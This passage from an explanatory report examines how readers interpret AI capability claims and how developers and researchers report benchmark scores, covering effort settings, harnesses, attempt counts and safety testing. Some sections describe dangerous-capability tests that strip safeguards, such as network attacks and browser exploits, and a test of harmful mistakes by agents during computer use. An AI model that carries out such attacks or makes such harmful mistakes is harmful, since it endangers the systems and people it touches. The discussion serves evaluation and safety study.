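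Readers expected about the same with or without "up to", so these results suggest that the phrase gives them little protection, but not that it misleads them. The 47% figure may have raised expectations in both versions, but no group saw an advertisement without a figure, so the study can't show by how much. A regulator who wants to change what readers expect may have to change the number itself, as a later British rule on broadband advertising did.

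Adding the average helped a little. It halved the share of people who personally believed that all or almost all users would save 47%. Of the people who saw the average, 26% gave 25% as their own estimate of a typical saving, compared with 6% of those who saw only "up to 47%". But the group's mean estimate barely changed. Only 30 of the 115 could recall both that the box was there and that it mentioned 25%, so many had probably missed it.

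Even among those 30, 43% took the advertisement to imply that half or more of users would save about 47%. Some of them may not have been mistaken, since the average would be 25% if exactly half of owners saved 47% and the other half saved 3%. An average of 25% does rule out almost everyone saving 47%, and only 7% of the people who recalled the box gave that answer, compared with 27% of the rest of the group. So the box corrected the belief it contradicted, at least for readers who noticed it. A sentence stating how many owners save 47% would have directly addressed the belief that at least half do.

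Hastak and Murphy also asked whether the company had done tests to support its claim, and 61% said yes. To correct for people who say yes to anything, Hastak and Murphy subtracted the average share who agreed with two made-up statements, that the windows were burglar-proof and that installation was free, which left 46%. Many readers evidently assume that a company has evidence for a claim like this, though the word "PROVEN" in the advertisement must have encouraged them. This assumption is the first step in the inference from "can rebook flights" to "usually rebooks flights".

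### General statements

"AI writes code" is a generic statement, like "birds lay eggs". It contains no "can", "up to" or number. *Differentiation and Generic Sentences* explains why linguists find generic statements hard to define. Most people accept that birds lay eggs, although male birds don't, and there is nothing abnormal about being male. One solution is to apply the sentence only to a relevant subset, such as mature females. A reader of "AI writes code" also has to guess the relevant subset, which might be the newest models, small programs, or code that a programmer will check.

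Brandone, Gelman and Hedglen (2015) describe experiments that the first two had published in 2010 with the psychologist Andrei Cimpian. The experiments used invented animals so that participants could not rely on what they already knew. When told that only 10% or 30% of lorches had purple feathers, participants often accepted the generic statement "Lorches have purple feathers" as true. Other participants, who read the statement and had to estimate the share themselves, estimated that nearly all lorches had purple feathers.

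As with the battery result, a speaker can truthfully use a sentence when the evidence is slight, and a listener who has only the sentence will infer much more. Some philosophers have thought this gap was unique to generic statements, but the experiments on "can" and "possible" suggest that it is more widespread.

Part of the gap could arise even if listeners reasoned perfectly. Suppose a listener knows that speakers use the sentence whenever at least 10% of the animals have the feature, and thinks every share from 10% to 100% is equally likely. The listener's best estimate is then 55%, far above the 10% minimum. If the listener also knows that birds of one species usually have similar feathers, the estimate should be even higher. For a claim about AI, the estimate would depend on what the reader already believes about machines. A reader who thinks of a calculator will expect near-perfect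 success, while one whose chatbot recently invented a reference will expect less.

People accept generic statements on slight evidence and then infer a lot from them, so such statements could help stereotypes spread. Cella, Marchak and colleagues (2022) examined this concern in *Generic Language for Social and Animal Kinds* by testing statements about both social groups and animals.

In the 2010 experiments, people accepted a generic statement more readily when the feature it described was dangerous or distinctive, not only when it was common. Mirabile, van Rooij and Schulz (2024), in *The role of impact on the meaning of generic sentences*, confirmed the effect of danger in three experiments but concluded that earlier work may have overestimated its size. They also surveyed people on standard examples from the linguistic literature and found fairly low endorsement of some, which is a reason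 for caution about theories that rest on a linguist's own sense of which sentences are true. If the effect of danger carries over to AI, people may accept "AI systems deceive their users" on less evidence than "AI systems schedule meetings".

A plain statement may also be more convincing than an emphatic one. Teigen reports that people trusted the statement that Jack has two cars more than the statement that it is *certain* he has two. Mentioning certainty may suggest that somebody doubted it. "The model rebooks flights" might likewise inspire more confidence than "the model will certainly rebook your flight".

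Specialists read general statements more narrowly than the public does, at least in their own fields. In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) asked 192 laypeople and 240 people with graduate or professional degrees how widely conclusions from psychology and medicine applied, on a five-point scale from "only to the people studied" to "all people". Each conclusion, such as "Statins reduce the risk of major adverse cardiovascular events", appeared in the present tense, in the past tense or with a hedge such as "might". Psychologists rated the present-tense generic statements 0.32 points lower than laypeople did, and biomedical researchers rated them 0.48 points lower. Experts from other fields did not differ significantly from laypeople, so familiarity with the field's methods seems to matter more than advanced education in general.

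An AI researcher who writes "AI agents fix software bugs" may likewise have limits in mind that a newspaper reader doesn't know about. A chatbot's summary of the research could widen this gap between what the researcher means and what the reader understands. Peters and colleagues gave the same task to ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1, and both models rated the generic statements as applying more broadly than laypeople did. These are 2025 models, and newer ones may behave differently.

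Across all participants, putting a conclusion in the past tense lowered its breadth rating by 0.36 points and slightly raised its credibility rating. Hedging lowered both. These ratings suggest that readers would interpret a laboratory's report that its model "was able to" solve a problem more narrowly than a general claim, and would not find the laboratory less credible for it.

### From batteries to AI systems

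None of these experiments asked people how often an AI system succeeds at a task. How plausibly their results apply to claims about AI depends on whether the claim contains a quantity.

Claims that contain a number, such as "the agent can work on its own for eight hours" or "the assistant can cut drafting time by 60%", are similar to the battery sentences because each gives one value from a range of results. The experiments suggest that writers often choose a value near the top of the range, that many readers expect results near that value, and that adding "up to" would change little.

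"The model can rebook a flight" differs from a claim about battery life because each attempt either succeeds or fails, so there is no range of hours from which to quote the maximum. But there may still be a range of tasks. A developer whose model has completed easy, moderate and hard tasks can choose which to name, and "can prove new theorems" is more interesting than "can check your algebra". If speakers choose tasks the way they choose battery-life figures, they will name the hardest task the model has ever completed, which is probably one it usually fails.

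Studies that ask people to translate words into percentages typically put "possible" at around 40% to 50%. If readers infer a similar success rate from "can", they will greatly overestimate GPT-6 Astra's performance on open Erdős problems, of which it settled 3%, and underestimate a model that rebooks 95 flights in 100. As systems improve at routine work, "can" may increasingly lead readers to underestimate them.

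The findings on products are another reason to doubt that readers always err in the same direction. Participants judged promised benefits to be less common than side effects when both were described with "can". Readers might therefore discount "our model can answer customers' questions" on a sales page, but take "the model can help an attacker to write malware" in a safety report as a description of what usually happens, even if the two success rates are identical.

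Differences between these cases and AI also make it uncertain whether the results transfer. A buyer usually gets one battery, and it lasts about as long today as it did yesterday. An AI system's success can vary with the task, the wording of the request and the attempt, and a user can often try again. People also have strong opinions about AI, and many use it every day, whereas nobody has experience of lorches.

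A simple survey experiment could directly test how people hear "can". Researchers could show one group the sentence "This model can rebook flights" and ask how many times in 100 attempts they would expect it to succeed. Other groups could see "rebooks flights", "rebooked a flight in a test" or a measured success rate. Another group should see no claim, so that the researchers could separate the effect of the wording from people's existing beliefs about AI.

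## What laboratories and researchers report about their tests

Most headline figures for new AI models appear to be single-attempt (pass@1) scores rather than the best of several attempts, but developers obtain them with settings that suit the model. For example, they may let it reason for as long as it can and run it in a harness where it does well. Academic studies often err the other way, testing old or cheap models with few tools and then drawing conclusions about AI in general.

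### How extra attempts entered the headlines

Chen and colleagues reported in the abstract of their 2021 paper that Codex, an early OpenAI coding model, solved 28.8% of a set of programming problems with one sample per problem and 70.2% with 100 samples per problem. Because the abstract gave the number of samples for each figure, readers had little reason to mistake 70.2% for typical performance.

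Some later launches were harder to interpret. In December 2023, Google announced that Gemini Ultra had scored 90.0% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, compared with 86.4% for OpenAI's GPT-4. For each question, Google had sampled 32 lines of reasoning from Gemini and taken the majority answer when enough of them agreed. GPT-4 had given one answer per question after seeing five worked examples. Under those simpler conditions, Gemini Ultra scored 83.7%, below GPT-4, according to Google's own technical report.

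OpenAI reported in *Learning to Reason with LLMs* (2024) that its reasoning model o1 averaged 74% on the AIME, a mathematics exam for strong American school students, with one sample per problem. The score was 83% with a majority vote among 64 samples, and 93% when a learned scoring rule chose the answer from 1,000 samples.

A similar chart caused a public dispute in February 2025, when Elon Musk's xAI launched Grok 3. The chart showed Grok 3 ahead of OpenAI's o3-mini-high on the 2025 AIME. Grok's highest score came from a majority vote among 64 samples, and xAI had left out the corresponding score for OpenAI's model. OpenAI employees objected because o3-mini-high scored higher on single attempts. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, replied that OpenAI had published similarly misleading charts, though those compared only OpenAI's own models.

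Other developers were more explicit that year. Google said that Gemini 2.5 Pro led on mathematics and science tests without majority voting. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4 repaired 72.5% of a set of 500 real software faults in ordinary attempts, and 79.4% when a scoring model chose among several parallel attempts.

### Release pages in 2026

By 2026, developers had moved much of the extra computing into a single attempt. Current models have an effort setting that controls how much they reason during a task. A pass@1 score may therefore reflect far more computing than most users would pay for.

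OpenAI's September 2026 release page, *GPT-6 Astra*, has tables containing 40 results for the model. A note below them reads, "Evaluation scores are the maximum at any effort," which means OpenAI published the highest score from any effort setting. None of the results has a label such as pass@4 or majority vote. The main text gives the number of attempts for only one test, SRE-Bench, and the table uses the single-attempt score for that test.

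Anthropic's practice is slightly different. Digital Applied (2026) notes in its guide to the Claude Fable 5 system card that the coding scores are averages over five trials at maximum effort, unless the card gives other settings. This average is still a pass@1 score. For Fable 5.1, the software company Vellum also gives the standard error on one test, a measure of how far chance could have moved the score.

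| | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5 series |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | Main text gives a number for one test only | Average of five trials (Fable 5) |
| Effort | Highest score at any setting | Maximum, unless noted (Fable 5) |
| Test conditions | OpenAI's research environment or API, which can differ slightly from ChatGPT | Anthropic modified at least two tests, according to OpenAI (Fable 5.1) |
| Error bars | None in the tables | Standard error of 3.5 to 4.5 points on Terminal-Bench-Science (Fable 5.1) |
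| Wording | "the best model for software engineering to date" | "state-of-the-art on nearly all tested benchmarks" (Fable 5) |

Both developers usually report a single-attempt score at a favourable effort setting. They rarely report a score for the best of several attempts, and OpenAI labels the one it gives.

Picking the highest score from several settings can bias the result slightly upward. Suppose a model is equally good at five effort settings and chance moves each measured score by about 2 points (one standard deviation). The highest of the five will then average about 2.3 points above the model's true level. The bias is smaller if one setting is clearly better than the others, because that setting will usually score highest even without help from chance.

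The difference between the developer's setting and the user's is larger. Digital Applied reports that Fable 5 scored about 11.5% at low effort and 30.9% at maximum effort on FrontierCode Diamond, a hard coding test. Over the same range, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 stayed between about 5% and 6%. A user who chooses low effort to save money would therefore lose most of Fable's advertised advantage. More effort doesn't always help, though. Anthropic corrected its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 two days after publishing it, changing the setting at which the model had done best on Vending-Bench, a test of running a simulated vending business, from "max effort" to "high effort".

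Maximum effort can also be slow and expensive. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* gives the newest Fable model 65 on the company's Intelligence Index, which combines many benchmarks. That was the highest score of any model, but each task took 44 minutes and cost $26.54 on average, more than for any of the other 72 models with a cost figure. Ordinary users would probably not choose this setting, and their questions would not cost that much if they did, because the index tasks are probably harder than most everyday requests.

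### The harness and the score

The harness affected one of OpenAI's most prominent results more than the effort setting did. OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra had scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 puzzle environments that players must work out without instructions. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) reports that the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, recorded two scores: 62.7% at maximum effort in the foundation's standard harness, and 99.9% at high effort with an adapter that carried Astra's reasoning from one request to the next and compressed long conversations.

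The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* treats this as a reason to discount the higher score, which seems too harsh. The adapter let Astra keep earlier work, which is different from giving it answers, and the run cost $18,817, compared with $26,098 in the standard harness. OpenAI says in a footnote that its settings are closer to real-world use and do not target this test. If ordinary users get the same memory features, 99.9% may be closer than 62.7% to typical performance on such puzzles.

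The comparison with other models is more doubtful. OpenAI's table lists 99.9% for Astra and 30.2% for Claude Opus 5, but the footnote describes the special harness only for Astra, so readers can't tell how much of the gap would remain if both models had the same memory features.

OpenAI also published results that did not favour its model. In the same tables, Astra scores 61.2 on the Intelligence Index, almost the same as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and below Fable 5.1's 65.7. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports similar results, but adds that Astra used a third as many tokens (the units of text that models produce) as Sol in coding tests. Someone who read only the top of the announcement would have seen the scores of 99.9% and 100% but not the Intelligence Index result.

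### Small leads without error bars

OpenAI calls Astra the best model for software engineering, but Astra leads on only three of its six coding results in OpenAI's table. On DeepSWE, it scored 74.1%, ahead of Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash at 73.8% and Claude Opus 5 at 73.7%. On the main FrontierCode test, it was 0.2 points behind Fable 5. Bjarnason and colleagues found that repeating a coding test under fixed settings could move a score by several points, so these small differences may be due to chance. Astra led clearly on a set of database tasks, with 63.9% to Fable 5.1's 57.8%, but OpenAI designed that test.

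Larger leads can also be uncertain. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of running scientific investigations on a computer, Astra scored 64.6% and Fable 5.1 scored 52.6%. Vellum gives standard errors of 3.5 to 4.5 points per model. If Astra's is similar and the errors are independent, the margin of error on the difference is about 10 to 12 points, so a 12-point lead only just exceeds it. But both models attempt the same tasks, which usually makes the comparison more precise.

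In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026), OpenAI promises "better results on demanding tasks with fewer output tokens". According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026), the new Astra gained 9 points on Terminal-Bench-Science and 5.2 points on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work with many steps. The old Astra scored 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, so the new one would score about 64.5%. A reader who learns only of the gain may not realise that the model is still far from a perfect score.

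Some independent leaderboards publish margins of error. EconoTimes' *Claude Fable 5.2 Tops 3D Scene Benchmark With 1,271 Elo* (2026) reports a test that gave models chess-style Elo ratings for building interactive 3D scenes. The 95% confidence interval was 1,246 to 1,297 for Fable 5.2 and 1,176 to 1,232 for second-placed Claude Sonnet 5.5. These ranges don't overlap, so the lead is probably real. But on the standard Elo scale, a 67-point lead means winning about 60% of direct comparisons, so the top-ranked model would still lose about two in five to the runner-up.

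### What a second figure adds

SRE-Bench tests whether a model can work out how a program functions without seeing its source code. OpenAI gave two figures for this test, and readers can learn a lot from the second.

| | One attempt | Within four attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 88.0% | 99.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.9% | 68.7% |

If Sol had a 55.9% chance of solving any task on each attempt, it would have solved about 96% of the tasks within four attempts. It solved only 68.7%, so its successes must have been concentrated on certain tasks. It failed nearly a third of the tasks on all four attempts, so retrying was of limited use.

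Astra failed in 12% of single attempts but failed four times in a row on only 0.8% of tasks, so nearly all its failures were on tasks it could also solve. A security analyst who can check the answers therefore has good reason to try again when Astra fails. When Sol failed, the task was often beyond it.

Neither figure shows what share of tasks Astra would solve on every attempt. If both come from the same four attempts per task, the share it solved in all four (pass^4) could be anywhere from 54% to 84%. The low end applies if its failures were spread thinly over many tasks, and the high end if they were concentrated on a few. OpenAI could have settled the question by publishing pass^4 as well.

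### Achievements without attempt counts

Some release pages list striking single achievements. The opening of Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that during testing the models solved two open problems in the physics of black holes, designed three working electronic devices and formalized the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. It doesn't say how many other problems or devices the company's staff tried.

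These are real accomplishments, and a failure rate would not make them less valuable to a physicist. Anthropic also says that the models have done these things, which is a narrower claim than that they "can solve open problems in physics". Readers in the experiments by Peters and colleagues took past-tense conclusions to apply less broadly than general ones. But a physicist deciding whether to spend a month working with the model would need to know whether it solved two of the three problems it tried, or two of 200.

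### When another model answers

Fable has safeguards that block some requests about biology and cybersecurity. Testers can have another Claude model answer those requests, so a score published for Fable may include that model's work.

Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) gives results from tests at maximum effort in which two versions of Claude Opus stood in when Fable refused. Counting those tasks as failures lowered Fable's score on the company's overall index slightly, from 67.87% to 66.85%. On Vals AI's SRE Bench, where the Opus models had helped with 195 of 262 tasks, the score fell by more than half, from 22.90% to 10.69%.

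*Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes the same difficulty for the original Fable 5, which ranked at or near the top when testers included the substitute's answers but much lower when they counted refusals as failures. A third method is to leave out the affected tasks. According to Newsroom America, OpenAI noted that the public results for Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam exclude nine tasks for this reason.

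The right score depends on the claim. A customer who has the substitute switched on gets an answer whether or not Fable refuses, so the combined score is a fair guide to typical performance but a poor guide to what Fable itself will do. A score that counts refusals as failures doesn't measure what the underlying model can do, because Mythos is the same model without the strongest of these safeguards. All three numbers could be accurate, but a reader who sees only "Fable scores 22.90%" can't tell what it measures.

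### What an audit of 5,816 models found

Leading developers' release pages are a small sample of published results. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) collected about 102,000 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. For each combination of model, benchmark and scoring method, they checked whether the record included the basic settings needed to rerun the test. These were the temperature and the maximum output length, and for agents also the harness, the evaluation plan and the limits on the test.

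At least one of these items was missing in 96.5% of cases. The maximum output length was missing in 95.6% and the temperature in 93.9%. None of the records for agents included the evaluation plan or the limits, though an agent's score may depend heavily on how long it can work and how much it can spend.

Reuel and colleagues also compared developers with outside testers on 180 model-benchmark pairs for which both had reported results. On average, the outside testers' records contained 16.6% of the basic settings and the developers' contained 0.0%.

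That zero probably understates how much developers report. Reuel and colleagues used automated tools to gather most of their data from test software and leaderboards, and such tools can miss settings that a developer describes in a footnote or a long PDF. The Fable 5 card, for instance, lists the effort, sampling and number of trials. But a customer comparing models on a leaderboard would miss those details too.

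Independent checks are also rare. Some 98.2% of the pairs of models and benchmarks had a score from only one party. Different organisations had reported the same measure in 181 cases, and their results differed by more than the audit's 5% threshold in 94 of them. The threshold does not allow for chance, so some of these gaps may be ordinary variation between runs. Others may come from different settings, but this is hard to establish because of the missing records.

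Benchmark documentation was also thin. Reuel and colleagues listed 28 items that a reader might need, including what the test is meant to measure and its known limitations. The median benchmark provided 10.7% of them. Nearly every record had a score, but few had the information a reader would need to determine whether "87% on customer service" came from cooperative simulated customers or real ones.

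Reuel and colleagues propose a layered record that would link each published number to its origin. In their example, the claim that "GPT-5 achieves 0.994 on MATH" comes from one testing company's results on the advanced portion of a 500-question version of the test. The record would show how much narrower this evidence is than the claim, which sounds as though it covers mathematics in general.

### When research papers understate what AI can do

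Most academic researchers have no model to sell, so they have less reason than developers to choose favourable settings. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) found that many of their papers instead tested models in unfavourable settings. It identified 18,574 papers from January 2022 to April 2026 that evaluated large language models in fields such as medicine, law, coding and education. An estimated 52.5% of the abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" as a category rather than the models tested.

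The models tested were often much weaker than the best available. Gringras and Salahshoor compared the models in each paper with the highest-scoring model publicly available at the time of the test. They used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks and on which GPT-5 scores 150. The median gap was 10.45 points, about 1.3 times the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, and it was growing by about 4 points a year.

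There are two reasons to treat the size of that gap cautiously. First, nearly any study will show some gap, because only one model can be the best. Second, most papers didn't say when the researchers tested the models, so Gringras and Salahshoor had to estimate the date. Among the 746 papers that did state a date and used a model with an index score, the median gap was only 3.52 points. Researchers who record dates may also choose newer models, but the true median could be well below 10.45.

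The settings matter as much as the age of the model. Some researchers test a cheaper model when a stronger one from the same family is available. Others give the model no tools or leave its reasoning mode off. Only 21.2% of the full papers about reasoning models reported whether reasoning was on. Gringras and Salahshoor calculate that nine settings that each preserve 90% of a model's performance would together preserve only 39% if their effects were independent. They acknowledge that the effects are not independent in practice, since extra reasoning may make up for a missing tool.

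In an invented clinical study, researchers test GPT-4o mini, a small 2024 model, without reasoning, tools or web search, and write that "LLMs fail at clinical diagnosis". Even if everyone acts honestly, a newspaper may shorten this to "AI fails at clinical diagnosis", and a doctor may conclude that no current system can help.

Claims that AI can't do a task are easier to overturn than claims that it can. If "can" requires only one success under some relevant settings, then an old model's success is good evidence that AI can do the task, and better models seldom make that claim false. The same model's failure does not establish that AI *can't* do it, because another model or harness might succeed. "AI can't diagnose this disease" may therefore be wrong on the day of publication, and becomes more likely to be wrong with every new release.

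Gringras and Salahshoor did not rerun any of the studies with better models, so they don't know how many conclusions would change. They propose VERSIO-AI, a 13-item checklist that covers the model's version and how the researchers elicited its performance. They want journals to enforce it, and research funders to require it and pay for access to stronger models. The checklist would not by itself prevent weak tests, but a reader who saw "GPT-4o mini, reasoning off" in an abstract would be less likely to assume the result applies to current AI in general.

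### Why safety tests look for the best case

Tests of dangerous capability are meant to measure what a determined person could obtain from a model, so average performance is a poor metric. An attacker who can retry without being noticed needs to break into a network only once. A model with a 5% chance of success per attempt would succeed at least once in 50 independent attempts about 92% of the time.

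Safety testers try to find the most that a model can do. They may remove its safeguards, supply specialist tools and allow many attempts, since a real attacker might do the same. If the model fails under ordinary settings, they learn little about what an expert could achieve with it. Gringras and Salahshoor cite work by the research group METR in which better methods of drawing out a model's abilities changed results on some agent tasks far more than using a newer model did.

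Developers use these tests to decide whether a model has reached a capability threshold. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) groups its biology tests by whether they help assess "High" or "Critical" capability, and a model that reaches a higher level needs stronger protections. For that decision, a low average with a few alarming successes can matter more than a good average on easy tasks.

The developer's incentives also differ here, because a high score helps to sell a product, but a high score for helping attackers can delay a release or force the company to restrict access. A reader therefore has reason to ask whether the developer chose unusually favourable settings for the results on a sales page, and whether the testers tried hard enough for those in a safety section.

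Successes in best-case testing can be frequent. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) describes tests by the UK's AI Security Institute on a simulated corporate network with strong defences. GPT-6.2 Astra completed all 12, and GPT-6 Astra completed 11 before an unrelated technical fault stopped the last one. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. If the 12 tests were comparable attempts, GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate would probably be at least 78%. Anyone who read "can attack a hardened network" as one lucky success would greatly underestimate how often the model succeeds.

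### A trial with novices

An expert's best result may be a poor guide to what a beginner can do. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026), Hong and colleagues randomly divided 153 people with little laboratory experience into two groups, one with access to AI models and the internet and one with the internet only. Both groups then attempted a core set of biology tasks in a real laboratory.

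Access to the models made no significant difference. Four participants in the AI group (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the others (6.6%). With so few completions, the trial could not have detected a modest effect. Its results are compatible with an increase of about 6 percentage points, which would nearly double the completion rate.

The AI group did better on four of the five separate tasks, which gave some hints of a benefit. In growing cells, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Pooling the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with an uncertainty range from 0.74 to 2.62.

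This is consistent with safety reports that found strong biological knowledge in models of the same period. A model may answer expert questions well while a novice using it asks the wrong question, misreads the advice or contaminates a sample. Repeated attempts also help much less in a laboratory than on a computer. A hacker learns within minutes whether an exploit works, whereas someone growing cells may wait days and then not know why the cells died.

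The trial is better evidence about typical performance than about the worst case. It tested beginners, while a safety team also has to consider a trained biologist with plenty of time. It also used models from mid-2025, which are much weaker than current ones. It is fair to conclude that those models gave novices little measurable help, but concluding that AI can't help novices with biology would repeat the mistake that Gringras and Salahshoor describe.

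### Two uses of "can" in one document

OpenAI's release page for GPT-6 Astra contains both kinds of claim. In the section on computer use, the company says that Astra "can take care of tedious tasks like filling out online forms", updating customer records and organising a calendar. The company is offering this to customers, who will reasonably expect Astra to succeed at these tasks most of the time.

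OpenAI makes a similar-looking claim in the cybersecurity section, that Astra "could use previously unknown vulnerabilities" to run code of its choice in well-defended browsers. The testers were experts, and they had switched off the safeguards that the released product has. OpenAI gives no success rate, but a warning hardly needs one, since even a single success would give browser makers reason to act.

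An ordinary customer can't get this second result, although the model can produce it. OpenAI says the released version will refuse to write even a demonstration of how to exploit a software flaw.

A success rate matters more for the form-filling claim than for the cybersecurity claim, but OpenAI doesn't give one for forms, customer records or calendars. The nearest figure is 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a general test of computer use. The test gives partial credit, so this is not the share of tasks that Astra finished. The score also covers only tasks that work without the internet, which excludes real online forms. An office manager could learn from it that Astra is better than Sol, which scored 65.7%, but not how many customer records Astra would get wrong.

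Safety figures can make a model's typical behaviour look worse than it is. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 2.4% on a test of harmful mistakes during computer use, where lower is better, and that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 22.0%. The testers chose tasks likely to provoke bad behaviour, so neither number estimates how often a model would misbehave in an ordinary office. The test also left out protections that customers normally have. With one of these switched on, Astra's score fell to 1.8% and Sol's to 4.3%, which narrowed the gap between them from 19.6 points to 2.5.

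## How often models succeed when the same task is repeated

OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra "can take care of" forms and customer records but gives no success rate. Other researchers have tested models by repeatedly giving them the same easy questions and everyday office tasks. The best current models answer the easy questions correctly nearly every time, but they often fail tasks involving files and email that they completed on another attempt.

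### Sixteen correct answers

Google DeepMind's test Humanity's First Exam has 544 questions that most people find easy. One shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many at the front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. Kelly and colleagues put each question to 18 models six times, without giving them tools such as web search or code.

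The questions come in 136 families, each with an original question, called the seed, and three variants that change the names, the order of the clauses or the layout of the picture. The answer may change too, but all four questions need the same skill, so a model that has the skill should get them all right.

The main score, family pass^4, estimates the chance that a model would answer all four questions correctly on four attempts each, which makes sixteen correct answers. The calculation has three steps:

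1. For each question, count the correct answers, c, among the six runs.
2. Work out the chance that four runs drawn at random from those six would all be correct. This is 100% if c is 6, 33% if c is 5, 7% if c is 4, and zero if c is 3 or less.
3. Multiply the results for the four questions.

The model's score is the average over all the families. This measure is severe because a single wrong answer in a family's 24 runs lowers that family's score from 100% to 33%. If the model gets one of the four questions right only half the time, the family scores zero.

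Family pass@4 is the chance that at least one of the sixteen answers is correct, and it is just as extreme in the other direction. A model can score 100% while getting three of the four questions wrong every time. It only needs to answer the remaining question correctly in three of six runs, since any four of those runs must include a correct answer.

| | pass@1 | pass@4 | pass^4 | Family pass@4 | Family pass^4 |
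|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.9% | 97.5% | 100% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 97.9% | 95.6% | 100% | 85.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 95.3% | 91.5% | 100% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 94.2% | 87.8% | 99.3% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 83.6% | 52.6% | 98.8% | 18.6% |

The top five models scored 96% to 98% on pass@1 and 100% on family pass@4, but averaged 85.8% on family pass^4. Kelly and colleagues conclude that leading models rarely fail such questions for lack of ability. That conclusion relies heavily on family pass@4, which a model can score 100% on by solving one question in each family of four. On average across the models, about half of the shortfall in family pass^4 came from questions that a model got wrong in all six runs, and those failures look more like a lack of ability than bad luck.

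GPT-6.2 Astra scored 97.8% with one attempt at each question and 97.9% with four, so nearly all its failures must be on the same 2% or so of questions, which it gets wrong almost every time.

The same model was much less consistent at low effort. Its pass@4 was still 97.9%, but its pass^4 fell to 90.7% and its family pass^4 to 74.3%. The extra reasoning at high effort made the model get the questions it could answer right every time, but did not increase the share of questions it could answer.

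Some of the drop from pass@1 to family pass^4 is arithmetic. If GPT-6.2 Astra had an independent 97.8% chance of getting each answer right, it would get all sixteen answers right only 70% of the time. It does better because its errors are concentrated on a few questions. The arithmetic also magnifies differences between models. On the same set of answers, Claude Opus 5.5 trails GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 points on pass@1 and by 29.4 points on family pass^4.

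### Which easy questions the models miss

Errors in reading pictures made up 73% of the wrong answers. Typically, a model miscounted objects or misjudged a position or direction. In 40% of the cases that Kelly and colleagues examined, the answer was off by one or had a single wrong element.

More reasoning helped far more on text questions than on visual ones. Moving from low to high effort raised Gemini 4 Carbon's family pass^4 from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and rule-following questions, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on visual ones. A claim that a model "can reason step by step" is therefore weak evidence that it can do visual tasks such as counting the keys on a ring.

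When one of the twelve best models failed any question in a family of four, it usually failed only one, and different models tended to fail the same one. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models got the same question wrong at least once. Models failed that question in 78 of 108 runs, compared with 11 of 324 runs for the other three questions combined.

A developer who tests one version of a task could therefore see a perfect score while a customer who uses a slightly different picture gets a wrong answer every time. Switching to another company's model may not help the customer.

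These failure rates do not apply to everyday questions, because Kelly and colleagues kept only seeds that some model had failed and filtered the variants in a similar way. Sixteen of the 18 models in the final test came out after this filtering, so the questions were not chosen for those models' own mistakes, but they are still of a kind that AI models tend to get wrong. The ban on tools may also have lowered the scores, since a model that can run code can easily count letters.

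Individual volunteers working with pen and paper also made mistakes. They answered 90.8% of the final seeds correctly, even though the researchers had removed any seed that fewer than three of four volunteers could solve. A person with an independent 90.8% chance on each question would get all four in a family right 68% of the time. The volunteers did not try the variants or repeat any questions, so there is no human score comparable to GPT-6.2 Astra's 92.4%.

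### Everyday jobs with files and email

Models are much less consistent on the work people give to personal assistants. *ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) contains 100 tasks based on patterns in more than 10 million real requests, such as choosing a restaurant for a group or checking receipts against a spreadsheet. For most tasks, the agent gets a short request and a workspace with nearly 200 files, some out of date or contradictory.

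The first version, in November, covered 12 models and 53,100 attempts, and a December revision covers 19 models and 84,600. Each model worked in up to five harnesses at three effort settings and made three attempts at every task in each combination. GPT-6 Astra had the highest average.

| | GPT-6 Astra | All models |
|---|---|---|
| Success in a single attempt | 62.5% | 42.9% |
| Succeeded in all three attempts | 48.8% | 26.5% |
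| Succeeded in one or two of the three | 26.3% | 33.4% |
| Failed all three | 24.9% | 40.1% |

In three attempts with the same harness and settings, Astra completed about half the tasks every time, about a quarter some of the time and about a quarter never. If it had had a 62.5% chance of success on every task, it would have succeeded at least once on 95% of them, but it did so on only 75.1%. Retrying helps with some tasks, but a user can't assume that a failed task will work on the second or third attempt.

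The average also depends on the settings. GPT-6.2 Astra passed 50.5% of its attempts at its lowest effort setting and 66.4% at its highest, which was the best result for any model at any setting.

These scores depend even more on what counts as success. In the restaurant task, the agent had to recommend a place that everyone could reach, afford and eat at, and name the files that settled the budget and timing. Together, the models chose the right restaurant in 828 of 846 attempts but met every requirement in only 220. In 518 attempts, the only mistake was not naming the right files.

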